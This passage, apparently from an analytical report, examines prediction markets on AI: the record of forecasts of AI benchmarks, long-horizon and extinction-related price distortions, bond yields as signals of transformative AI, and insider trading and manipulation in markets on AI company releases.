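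Polymarket's contract had a similar title and attracted about $1 million in trading. But Struct's record of the trades, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, shows that the contract could pay out only if an AI won one of two competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* also relied on the organisers of these competitions. Yudkowsky had complained that the Grand Challenge required developers to make their system public before the olympiad, and OpenAI's winning model was an unreleased experiment. In the last recorded trades on Polymarket, a Yes sold for 0.1 cents.

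Scoring both platforms on whether "AI won gold" would make Manifold's traders look far better, but the two groups were forecasting different events. On another Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, a commenter noticed that the price was 70% while real-money markets were at 30%. Another user guessed that the real-money contracts required an open-source AI.

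Metaculus also asked about different versions of this milestone. The crowd's median date for a gold medal was December 2025 in *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* (2024) and April 2026 in *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021). Only 21 people had forecast on the first question.

### The record on AI

The best-known comparison of human forecasts on AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022 it brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 of its 172 questions to settle. Four were about AI performance, and the participants gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

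| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology.

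Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but still did not clearly beat the trend formula. Extending a trend is free, so a market on a benchmark is worth paying for only if it forecasts more accurately.

Manifold's 40% was much closer to the olympiad result than the superforecasters' 2.3%, but Manifold's traders had seen three more years of progress. A fair comparison would use market prices from the summer of 2022. Individuals' forecasts from that year don't suggest that traders would have been far ahead of the superforecasters. In February 2022, Christiano put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%. When one of the OpenAI researchers announced the 2025 result, the announcement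 recalled a 2021 forecast that AI would score just 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025.

The 40% may not have been a bad forecast either. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. Five correct answers were just enough for gold, so the same models might have missed it with a harder set of problems.

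A public crowd of forecasters made the same kind of error as the tournament's participants. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 had settled clearly by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) reports that the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of publications. These errors balanced out, so the forecasts showed no bias overall. On *AI wins IOI gold medal* (qumeric, 2022), a Metaculus question about the programming olympiad, the crowd predicted 28 November 2025, almost ten months later than the date on which the question settled.

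Open Philanthropy also reports that about 70% of the crowd's final forecasts did better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. The crowd's average score was 0.7, compared with 2.17 for all similar Metaculus questions (higher is better), though the AI questions may have been harder. A separate analysis by Metaculus gave its AI forecasts a Brier score of 0.207, slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

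Shorter forecasts have done better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that asked 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, to forecast the end of 2025 about a year ahead:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
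| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were nearly right on two benchmarks. Their forecast for Cybench was too low, partly because some expected developers not to publish scores that might look alarming. They did worse on revenue and public opinion. Many assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so scepticism about AI doesn't explain the low revenue forecast.

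Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to tell much about accuracy.

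The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks experts and superforecasters about AI at regular intervals, but many of its questions concern 2030 or 2040. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. If the chance is the same in each of the fifteen years, it is about 6% a year.

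The panel may be underestimating progress on benchmarks, as participants in the 2022 tournament did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes its median forecasts for a difficult coding test as low and notes the earlier underestimates. But the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. About half of the variation in the experts' answers comes from disagreement between them, which would make it harder to interpret a market price as their average belief.

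Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, especially several years ahead, and the Metaculus crowd did too. It is still uncertain whether traders with money at stake would have made a smaller error on the same questions. The evidence on forecasts of AI laws and model releases is less direct, because it comes from political and technology contracts in general.

### Whether accuracy falls where value rises

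Allensworth argues that markets forecast important events less well than trivial ones, whereas the case for markets on important subjects assumes they forecast both about equally well. In her view, markets do worst when few people know the facts or those who do keep them secret, when one person decides the outcome, or when the event is an unlikely catastrophe. She thinks the law most needs forecasts in these cases, and they include many of the important questions about AI.

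Her main example is President Bush's choice of a Supreme Court justice in 2005. Hours before the announcement, traders were paying 80 cents for a contract on Edith Clement, while the price of a contract on John Roberts, whom Bush chose, implied a chance of about 2%. A White House aide who knew of the choice could have made money by trading, but would have risked their career. Hewlett-Packard's sales staff, by contrast, had only been hiding slightly better sales prospects from their managers, so a modest reward was enough to get them to reveal this.

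The release date of company X's model Y is more like the aide's secret, but other facts about AI may not exist yet for anyone to reveal. After the olympiad, Willison (2025) quoted a comment that people at leading AI companies usually know what the best systems can do months before anyone else. But this result came from new techniques and surprised many of OpenAI's own researchers, so a larger reward for insiders would not have produced a much earlier warning.

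Allensworth's other examples of decisions by individuals include John McCain's choice of Sarah Palin as his running mate in 2008, when traders favoured Tim Pawlenty. A company's decision to pause AI development could be just as hard to predict. But a few misses are weak evidence that prices are inaccurate, because even if prices are right, one in five events priced at 80 cents won't happen. Allensworth accepts that Clement's chance may have been 80%.

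Hanson replies to this kind of criticism that markets should be compared with other methods on the same question. In June 2025, when President Trump said he was considering a strike on Iran's nuclear programme, many Middle East experts dismissed the idea, according to an article that Asterisk cites. Prediction markets put the chance of a strike that week at 58%, and American bombers were already on their way. The market price was a better guide than those experts, even though the decision was largely up to one man.

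In the Clement case, the market did no worse than the newspapers, because traders followed press reports that she was the likely choice. The case therefore doesn't show that markets are unusually bad at such questions, but it also gives sponsors no reason to pay for one, since they need a forecast that is better than the free ones. The free ones may soon include forecasts by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models now match superforecasters on one test.

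Rare catastrophes are the hardest events for markets to price accurately. Kalshi's prices can't go below 1 cent, so a regulator who should act if the chance of a disaster is above one in a thousand will always see a price above that threshold. Such prices are also hard to check. Among 100 unrelated contracts at 2 cents, an average of two should pay out if the price is right and one if it is twice as high as it should be, a difference too small to detect reliably. Asterisk describes a Kalshi contract on whether German Covid cases would exceed 35,000 in the last full week of 2021. It traded at 3 cents a week before the Omicron variant hit, and then paid out.

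Other methods don't help much here either. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so we can't use their records so far to decide whether to trust the worried forecasters or the calm ones.

Allensworth also says that markets work well when many people each know a little, the outcome depends on many decisions, and the contract has a clear ending. The college's contract on call-centre employment meets all these conditions and could affect many students' careers. Its main weakness is a shortage of traders. The hospital's contract is a mixed case because the criminals will hide their plans, but security researchers can test the new AI tool themselves. How well a market can forecast an event therefore depends more on who knows what than on how much is at stake.

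Lower accuracy would also have to reduce a forecast's value greatly to cancel the effect of higher stakes. The hospital's forecast was worth 5% of the possible loss. If another decision has a thousand times as much at stake, a market on it is still worth more unless the forecast loses 99.9% of its value per dollar at stake. A small decline in accuracy wouldn't normally do that, but the value can drop suddenly to zero if the price no longer moves far enough to change the decision.

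## Forecasts many years ahead, and outcomes that change what money is worth

A price can also stay wrong because traders would earn less by correcting it than from a savings account. Suppose a contract pays $1 in December 2031 if a federal law then requires AI companies to report serious accidents. Ana knows the chance is 90%, and a Yes share costs 80 cents. If the contract settled next week, she would buy as many shares as she could. But this one would tie up her money for five years, and the exchange pays no interest on it.

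At 4% a year, a dollar invested elsewhere grows to 1.04⁵, or about $1.22, in five years. A Yes pays Ana 90 cents on average, so buying it beats investing only if it costs less than about 74 cents. A No pays 10 cents on average, so it has to cost less than about 8 cents, which means Yes has to cost more than about 92 cents. Between 74 and 92 cents, a trader who knows the true chance does no better by buying either side and waiting than by investing elsewhere.

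For an event with probability q, an interest rate r and a wait of T years, this range runs from

q / (1 + r)^T to 1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)^T.

Its width doesn't depend on q, because a Yes and a No together always cost a dollar now and return the same dollar at the end. At 4%, the ranges are:

| Years to settlement | True chance 90% | True chance 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 to 90 cents | 2 to 6 cents |
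| 2 | 83 to 91 cents | 2 to 9 cents |
| 5 | 74 to 92 cents | 2 to 19 cents |
| 10 | 61 to 93 cents | 1 to 34 cents |

The last column shows a problem for forecasts of AI disasters. A regulator who acts when the chance is above 10% might act on a five-year contract priced at 15 cents, even if the true chance is 2%. The range is wider for traders who expect to earn 10% a year in shares, and for the accident law it would run from 56 to 94 cents.

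Ana can sell before 2031. If the price rises from 80 to 90 cents within a year, she can make 12.5% by then. But she would be relying on other traders to correct the price, and they have as little reason to do so as she does.

The formula shows when correcting a price stops being profitable, but it doesn't predict the price. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) explains the economist Werner Antweiler's argument that the price will lean toward 50 cents because the cheaper side ties up less money. If a contract worth 20 cents trades at 18, a buyer of Yes expects to gain 11%. If it trades at 22, a buyer of No pays 78 cents for something worth 80 and expects to gain less than 3%. Traders therefore have more reason to correct an underpriced long shot than an overpriced one.

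### How large the error has been

Lionel Page and Robert Clemen looked for this pattern in more than 500,000 trades on Intrade, a now-closed exchange. In markets with over 100 days to run, prices of 20 and 80 cents were 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points too close to 50. Distant events are also harder to forecast, so these figures don't isolate the effect of waiting.

In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) tried to isolate the effect of tying up traders' money by studying Polymarket contracts whose outcome was hardly in doubt. For months, a No on "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" cost about 96 cents. Buying No at that price would have earned about 4.2%, roughly what a savings account paid, so the 4-cent price of Yes may have had little to do with how likely traders thought the Second Coming was.

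They selected contracts that stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week and never sharply reversed. They then used the highest prices at each length of time before settlement to estimate the return that traders require for waiting, which averaged 3.1% to 6.9% a year depending on the method. Before any adjustment, the underpricing of near-certain contracts grew by about 1.7 points for every additional 100 days until settlement. Adjusting for the required return removed 48% to 88% of that growth.

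Some of the apparent charge for waiting may be real doubt, since the traders, unlike the researchers, couldn't know that these prices would never reverse. The adjustment also improved Brier scores by less than 1%. Most forecast error comes from uncertainty about the event, which a correction for interest can't remove.

Maresca ran an experiment with 400 simulated markets, each with ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as traders. The true chance of the event was either 5% or 95%. Moving settlement from four days away to two years away added only 0.72 points of error, while an extended version of Antweiler's model predicted about 6. Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem. But the experiment left out cautious traders, because in trial runs they put most or all of their money elsewhere. Real markets also lose these traders and their knowledge. The result is encouraging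 for two-year contracts but is little evidence about ten-year ones.

### Ways to make waiting cheaper

The simplest remedy is to pay interest on stakes. Kalshi began paying it in October 2024, at 4.05% on both cash and open positions. The rate has since varied. Maresca gives 3.25% for early 2026, and a Kalshi help page lists 3.50%. Polymarket pays 4%, but only in certain markets. blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions* names markets on American elections and on the leadership of countries such as Russia and China, but none on AI.

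If Ana earned 3.5% on her stake and the price didn't change in the meantime, the range for the accident law would shrink from 74–92 cents to about 87–90. In Maresca's simulations, interest removed about 83% of the error that the longer wait had added. It also raised the share of traders' wealth in the market from 17% to 62%.

Interest helps less if a trader would otherwise hold stocks. If the trader expects stocks to return 10% a year, the range would still run from 63 to 93 cents. Both platforms can change their interest rates at any time, so traders can't count on today's rate lasting until 2031. They also pay interest on a position's current value, so a trader whose contracts halve in price earns half as much interest.

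Gebele and Matthes point out a possible side effect of paying interest in only some markets. A trader who holds both a Yes and a No share in one of Polymarket's rewarded markets earns 4% whatever the outcome. Traders might demand a higher return in the unrewarded markets, which could make long-term contracts on AI less accurate. The researchers don't yet see this clearly in the data.

Paying interest on bets also doesn't make a distant event exciting. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) argues that gamblers want quick results, and that savers will stay away because an ordinary account pays interest without the risk of losing a bet. In March 2024, people had bet £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, compared with £227,421 on a match in progress between two little-known players in Naples.

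Polymarket can release some money early when a question has several possible answers. Suppose eight companies compete to have the best AI model, and a trader holds a No on seven of them. At least six of those contracts must pay $1, so Polymarket lets her trade all seven for $6 in cash and a Yes on the eighth. Gebele and Matthes find that prices of near-certain contracts stay closer to a dollar in such markets, especially those with many outcomes. Traders can't release money this way on a simple yes-or-no question like the one about the accident law.

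A more thorough remedy is to hold the stakes in shares or bonds. The contract would then pay one unit of an index fund instead of one dollar, and its price would be a fraction of a unit. If Ana meant to keep her savings in that fund, she would give up nothing by waiting, so for her the range would disappear. Gebele and Matthes mention one platform, TrueO, that uses an interest-earning token as collateral. Kalshi's and Polymarket's contracts still pay a fixed dollar.

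A sponsor could also replace the five-year contract with a chain of one-year contracts. In December 2027, the first would pay the price of the second. A year later, the second would pay the price of the third, and so on until the fifth, which would pay out on the law itself. Each trader's money would be free again after a year, on a date known in advance. At 4%, each contract's range would be only about 4 cents wide.

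But a chain doesn't guarantee a better forecast. If every contract in it were as underpriced as its range allows, the first would cost $0.90 divided by 1.04 five times, which is 74 cents again. The chain helps if traders expect the later prices to be accurate, but an ordinary contract that people can easily sell early offers much the same advantage. The chain also gives a manipulator five prices to push instead of one.

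### What a dollar is worth when the contract pays

All of this assumes that a dollar is equally useful however the event turns out. For the largest questions about AI, it may not be. Suppose an extra dollar is worth k times as much to traders if the event happens as it is if the event doesn't. Leaving interest aside, the price at which they are willing to trade either way is

p = kq / (kq + 1 − q).

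Here are the prices of four contracts on events that each have a 20% chance:

| Event | Worth of an extra dollar if it happens (k) | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Traders lose half their income | 2 | 33 cents |
| Traders' incomes stay the same | 1 | 20 cents |
| Traders become four times as rich | ¼ | 6 cents |
| Human extinction | 0 | 0 |

The values of k come from logarithmic utility, under which a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. People will pay extra for a contract on mass job loss, as they do for insurance, because it pays out when they most need the money. They will pay less for a contract on great abundance because it pays out when they need the money least.

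Traders won't all have the same k. A call-centre worker who would lose half her income will pay up to 33 cents for a contract on mass job loss, while an investor whose wealth would double will sell one for anything above 11 cents. They could trade at any price in between, and the price will depend partly on how much money each group brings. If workers like the one above set the price of the college's contract on call-centre jobs, 25 cents would correspond to a 14% chance.

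Paying in shares can cancel this distortion for some traders. Suppose abundance would make the index fund four times as valuable and Ana four times as rich. Each dollar would be worth a quarter as much to her, but a unit of the fund would be worth four times as many dollars, so 20% of a unit is the right price for her. A trader whose income stayed the same would value the contract at 50% of a unit, because a win would pay in shares that had quadrupled in value.

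A bet on human extinction can't pay its winner. Someone certain that AI will kill everyone by 2035 still has no reason to buy a Yes share at any price, and anyone who sells one will never have to pay out. A price near zero is therefore not evidence that the risk is small.

The possibility of extinction also distorts the prices of contracts on other subjects. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, show that the ratio of two prices depends only on futures in which money still has value, provided both assets pay out on the same date. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2035, a 27% chance of mass job loss, and a 63% chance of neither. Traders ignore the chance of extinction, so a contract that pays a dollar if there is mass job loss costs 27/90 of a dollar, or 30 cents, instead of 27. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*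 adds that people may expect somebody to seize their winnings, which would have a similar effect.

Someone who expects extinction can still bet on it by taking the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 2030. If Caplan could otherwise have earned 2% a year after inflation, he breaks even on average at a 35% chance of doom. The bet depends on Yudkowsky being able and willing to pay in 2030. It is also effectively a loan, and there is already a very large market for loans.

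### Reading AI forecasts from interest rates

If many people expected the world to end, they would borrow and spend, or at least stop saving, and lenders could charge more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of abundance would have the same effect, since people who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save now. The textbook formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, combines the two:

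real rate = ρ + δ + γ × g.

Here ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its worth as people grow richer. Under logarithmic utility γ is 1, so raising expected growth from 2% a year to 30%, the paper's benchmark for transformative AI, would add 28 percentage points to the interest rate. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add 5 percentage points.

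Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. Faster growth would raise profits, but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction would push share prices down. Interest rates would rise with either faster growth or a risk of extinction. To check the link with growth, Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of inflation forecasts from 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates.

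Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post in early 2023. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the market was badly wrong. Rates have risen since. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but not unusual by historical standards. He attributed the rise mainly to central banks fighting inflation, and thought borrowing to build data centres had probably contributed.

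Halperin claims only that markets aren't confidently expecting growth of 30% soon. He says an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect in these rates. A modest chance of an extreme outcome would also be hard to detect. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that extinction or abundance will make a bond's payout worthless to them before it arrives in 30 years. The bond loses 10% of its value today, which raises its annual yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. Even a 50% chance would add only about 2.3 points.

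Forecasters can look up bond prices for free, and far more money is invested in bonds than in any contract on AI. But several economists doubt that good news about AI would raise interest rates. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), points out that growth brings new and better goods as well as more of the old ones. If people expect to be able to buy a cure in 2040 that doesn't exist today, they have a reason to save more, which tends to lower interest rates.

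Maresca gives a different reason in another paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets. People who rely on wages may expect to become poorer even as the economy grows quickly, so they accept a low return in exchange for safe savings. For them, a government bond is insurance against lost income, as the contract on mass job loss would be.

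The evidence so far does not fit the simple theory. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, but it is less clear over 30 days.

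Under the textbook formula, falling yields mean investors expected slower growth or thought an extreme outcome was less likely. Each release would have cut expected growth by about 0.05 points a year, and all 30 together by about 1.5 points. Andrews and Farboodi consider these effects surprisingly large and look at other explanations, including Maresca's.

Kung, Lustig and Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) proposes that faster growth makes government debt safer, because tax revenue rises much more than spending. It estimates that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American debt. If that were the explanation, the cost of insuring against an American default should also have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi find no strong pattern in it. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*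 (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download, which also needs explaining.

These studies suggest that bond investors pay attention to AI. But economists disagree about whether good news about AI should push yields up or down, so nobody can yet use yields to work out the probability of transformative AI or a date for its arrival. Today's rates are evidence that the market doesn't confidently expect explosive growth, but only if one accepts the textbook formula.

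### Nearer events as stand-ins

A sponsor can avoid much of this by asking a question that will settle soon and bears on the distant event. Empiricrafting suggests terms of one, two and five years for its contracts on employment and wages. Traders lose little by waiting one or two years, and the winners can expect to be alive and still need money when they are paid.

Suppose a government will expand retraining if the chance that AI does most office work by 2040 is above 40%. Its advisers currently say 30%. They would raise that to 50% if an AI system had kept a company's accounts for a year without help by the end of 2028, and lower it to 20% if none had. A sponsor opens a market on the accounts. If its price in dollars is x, the chance for 2040 is

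0.50x + 0.20(1 − x).

At a price of 33 cents, this gives the advisers' figure of 30%. If the price rises to 60 cents, the chance rises to 38%, and the government still does nothing. The price would have to pass 67 cents to change the decision.

The weak point is the advisers' two estimates, 50% and 20%. No trader has staked money on them, so the market can be right about the accounts while the forecast for 2040 is badly wrong. The indicator can also become less informative after the sponsor has chosen it. If developers train a system specifically to keep accounts, its success will be weaker evidence about the rest of office work, and the advisers' forecast should then be below 50%.

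Forecasts of AI progress can also move in different directions, so following only one can mislead a reader. For 13 of the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, the Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved later around the release date, which they counted as bad news for AI progress. But around those same 13 releases, the Metaculus probability that AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040 rose three times and fell only once.

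The question about 2040 is no longer much use as an indicator, because its probability has been above 95% since the autumn of 2023 and even very good news can hardly raise it. Metaculus has a question on when the world economy will first grow by more than 30% in a year, which is much closer to what Chow and colleagues want to know. By June 2026, that question had 144 forecasters, compared with more than 1,900 for the question on general AI.

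## Insider trading, manipulation and sabotage in AI markets

Traders don't have to wait long for short-term questions to settle, but in AI these questions often concern something a few people already know. Employees of an AI company may know when its next model will be released, and one of their managers can change the date.

### Bets on AI companies' secrets

In December 2025 several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. The Information calculated from trading records that four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. The bets may have come from an OpenAI employee or from an outsider who followed the rumours closely, and it's impossible to tell which from the trades alone.

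OpenAI has confirmed one case, in which it dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report from early 2026 quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the trades were related to GPT-5.2.

Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, suspects many more cases of insider trading. Polymarket's trades appear on a public blockchain, where people trade through pseudonymous accounts called wallets. The firm flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspicious around OpenAI events since March 2023, based on each wallet's age, trading history and bet size. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, a new wallet bet that he would return. It made over $16,000 and never bet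 again. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 wallets that had never traded before bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

The browser bets are hard to explain by luck, though one person could own all 13 wallets. The longer list is weaker evidence, because some people open an account to make a single large bet, and some of them will win. To judge the list, we would need to know how many new wallets bet just as heavily on the wrong dates.

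In a much larger case, federal prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with fraud and money laundering in May 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that the engineer risked about $2.75 million on markets related to Google's internal data and made about $1.2 million. One bet was that a particular singer would be the most searched-for person of 2025, which Polymarket's traders gave almost no chance. The bet had nothing to do with AI, but it shows how many people can have access to a company secret. Every Google employee had access to the tool that contained the information, according to a company statement in Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026).

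### What the rules forbid

*Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main American anti-fraud rule for prediction market contracts does not generally require traders to reveal what they know. Trading on confidential information is generally unlawful only if the trader obtained it by deception or used it in breach of a duty to its source. For example, an analyst who works out a model's release date from the developer's job adverts can legally bet on it, but an employee who has promised the developer confidentiality can't.

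The CFTC applied these principles to prediction markets in an advisory on 25 February 2026. According to Gibson Dunn's summary, *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026), traders may break federal law or an exchange's rules if they use confidential information in breach of a duty, for example to an employer, or if they trade on an event they can directly or indirectly influence.

In April, prosecutors charged an American soldier with using classified information to bet on the operation against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) calls this the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market and puts the profit at $409,881. In August, Tupikova's *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (2026) reported that the exchange had begun referring suspects to prosecutors itself.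 A month later, Tupikova's *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (2026) covered a case at one of the big accounting firms.

The Google engineer has asked the court to dismiss the charges. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), his lawyers argue that the bets were ordinary gambling and not derivatives, that American law doesn't apply to a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. If a court accepted the first argument, the CFTC would also find it hard to act against employees who bet on AI releases.

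Exchanges can forbid more than the law does, and they have become stricter. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once praised the site for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. In early 2026 Kalshi banned two people it accused of insider trading, including a video editor for the YouTuber MrBeast. In June it introduced employment checks for traders in sensitive markets, according to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*. By October it was examining a handful of small bets that correctly picked the next White House press secretary, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026).

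A new CFTC rule will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities and, from 29 January 2027, will change how they report trades (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). The rule may miss bets like those on OpenAI's browser, because a Panama-based entity runs Polymarket's main site, which isn't open to Americans.

### Whether insiders should trade

Suppose Y's contract trades at 30 cents in February, and an employee who knows that Y will come out in March buys until the price reaches 90. When Y comes out, the squared error of the February forecast is 0.01 instead of 0.49. The more accurate price also helps the start-up that is deciding on its lease. The market's ordinary forecast was worth $100,000 to the start-up, and a perfect one would be worth $280,000.

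The suspected insiders traded much later than that. The bets on GPT-5.2 came within about a week of the release, and the browser bets within two days. A start-up that must decide on a lease in February gains nothing from a price that jumps on 29 March. Employees have good reasons to wait, since release plans change and an early bet ties up their money for longer.

A more ambitious argument is that insiders' trades could show the public what is happening inside AI companies. Suppose several employees learn that Y has failed a safety test, a secret that matters to far more people than a launch date does. None of them wants to accuse X in public, but they bet against a March release, and the price falls from 80 cents to 30. Journalists and regulators then have a reason to ask questions, perhaps months before X would have told anyone.

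But the price doesn't show why it fell. The same fall could happen because X is short of computing power or would rather launch at a conference in April. A whistleblower can describe the failed test, which a trader can't do just by moving the price. An insider also can't trade on the secret unless somebody has listed a contract that it affects.

In general, accurate prices probably don't depend on insiders. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) describes a study that tested whether each of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts had beaten random betting. About 3% of the accounts, or some 54,000, were responsible for most of the movement of prices toward the right answer. The study identified 1,950 accounts as possible insiders. The insiders' share is likely to be larger for contracts like the one on Y, because outsiders can find out so little. In the cases that have come to light, 87.5%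 of the bets were on contracts of this type, which depend on whether something happens by a stated date.

The most obvious objection to insider trading is that the employee breaks a promise. X also loses control over when its competitors find out about its plans. If a contract on a release by 15 March trades at 5 cents and one on a release by 31 March trades at 90 cents, X's rivals know which fortnight to prepare for. X may then tell fewer of its staff about its plans and test results, which would make it harder for them to notice problems. An employee who has found a problem worth betting on also has a reason to keep quiet about it until they have placed the bet.

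Other traders may leave as well. If one buyer in five knows that Y is about to come out, a market maker has to charge 44 cents to break even on a contract that would otherwise be worth 30, and few people will pay that. Makers then withdraw their offers, and the price no longer responds to public news either. But makers in the market on Jeff Bezos and the Super Bowl still came out ahead, because so many people were betting for fun.

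Hanson sensibly proposes that the rules on which secrets a market may reveal should be the same as for journalism. Newspapers often print what a company wanted to keep quiet, and the law usually allows it, though the employee who talked may lose their job. Companies protect their secrets mainly by choosing whom to tell. Under Hanson's rule, an exchange could list the contract on Y, and X could dismiss an employee who traded on it. The law would keep a subject off the exchange only if it also kept it out of the newspapers.

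A price can reveal more than a leak, though. A reporter may have one source, whereas a price combines small pieces of information from many traders, even if none of them gave away anything important. An editor can withhold details that would endanger people, but a market has no one to do this. The market also pays its sources, which most newspapers refuse to do. Landymore (2026) argues in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* that such bets broadcast military plans to the world. In the hours before Iran's attack on Israel in October 2024, for example, six new wallets bought Yes at prices as low as 10 cents and made about $1.2 million.

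These differences hardly matter for a contract on Y's release date, but they would matter a great deal for one on whether Y can help someone make a biological weapon, because criminals could learn from a rising price which model to try.

### Paying to move a price

Insiders bet to make money, whereas a manipulator is willing to lose money to move a price that somebody else will act on. With b at $10,000, for example, the company selling security software would lose $1,927 on average by pushing the price from 20 cents to 50 cents so that the hospital prepares.

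In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009), Hanson and Ryan Oprea argue that such a company can improve the forecast. Other traders can win the money it loses, so informed people have more reason to trade and do research. In their model, traders know that a manipulator may be present but are unsure which price it wants. They allow in advance for the push they expect on average, so that part has no effect on the price. The less predictable the push, the more they can earn by correcting it.

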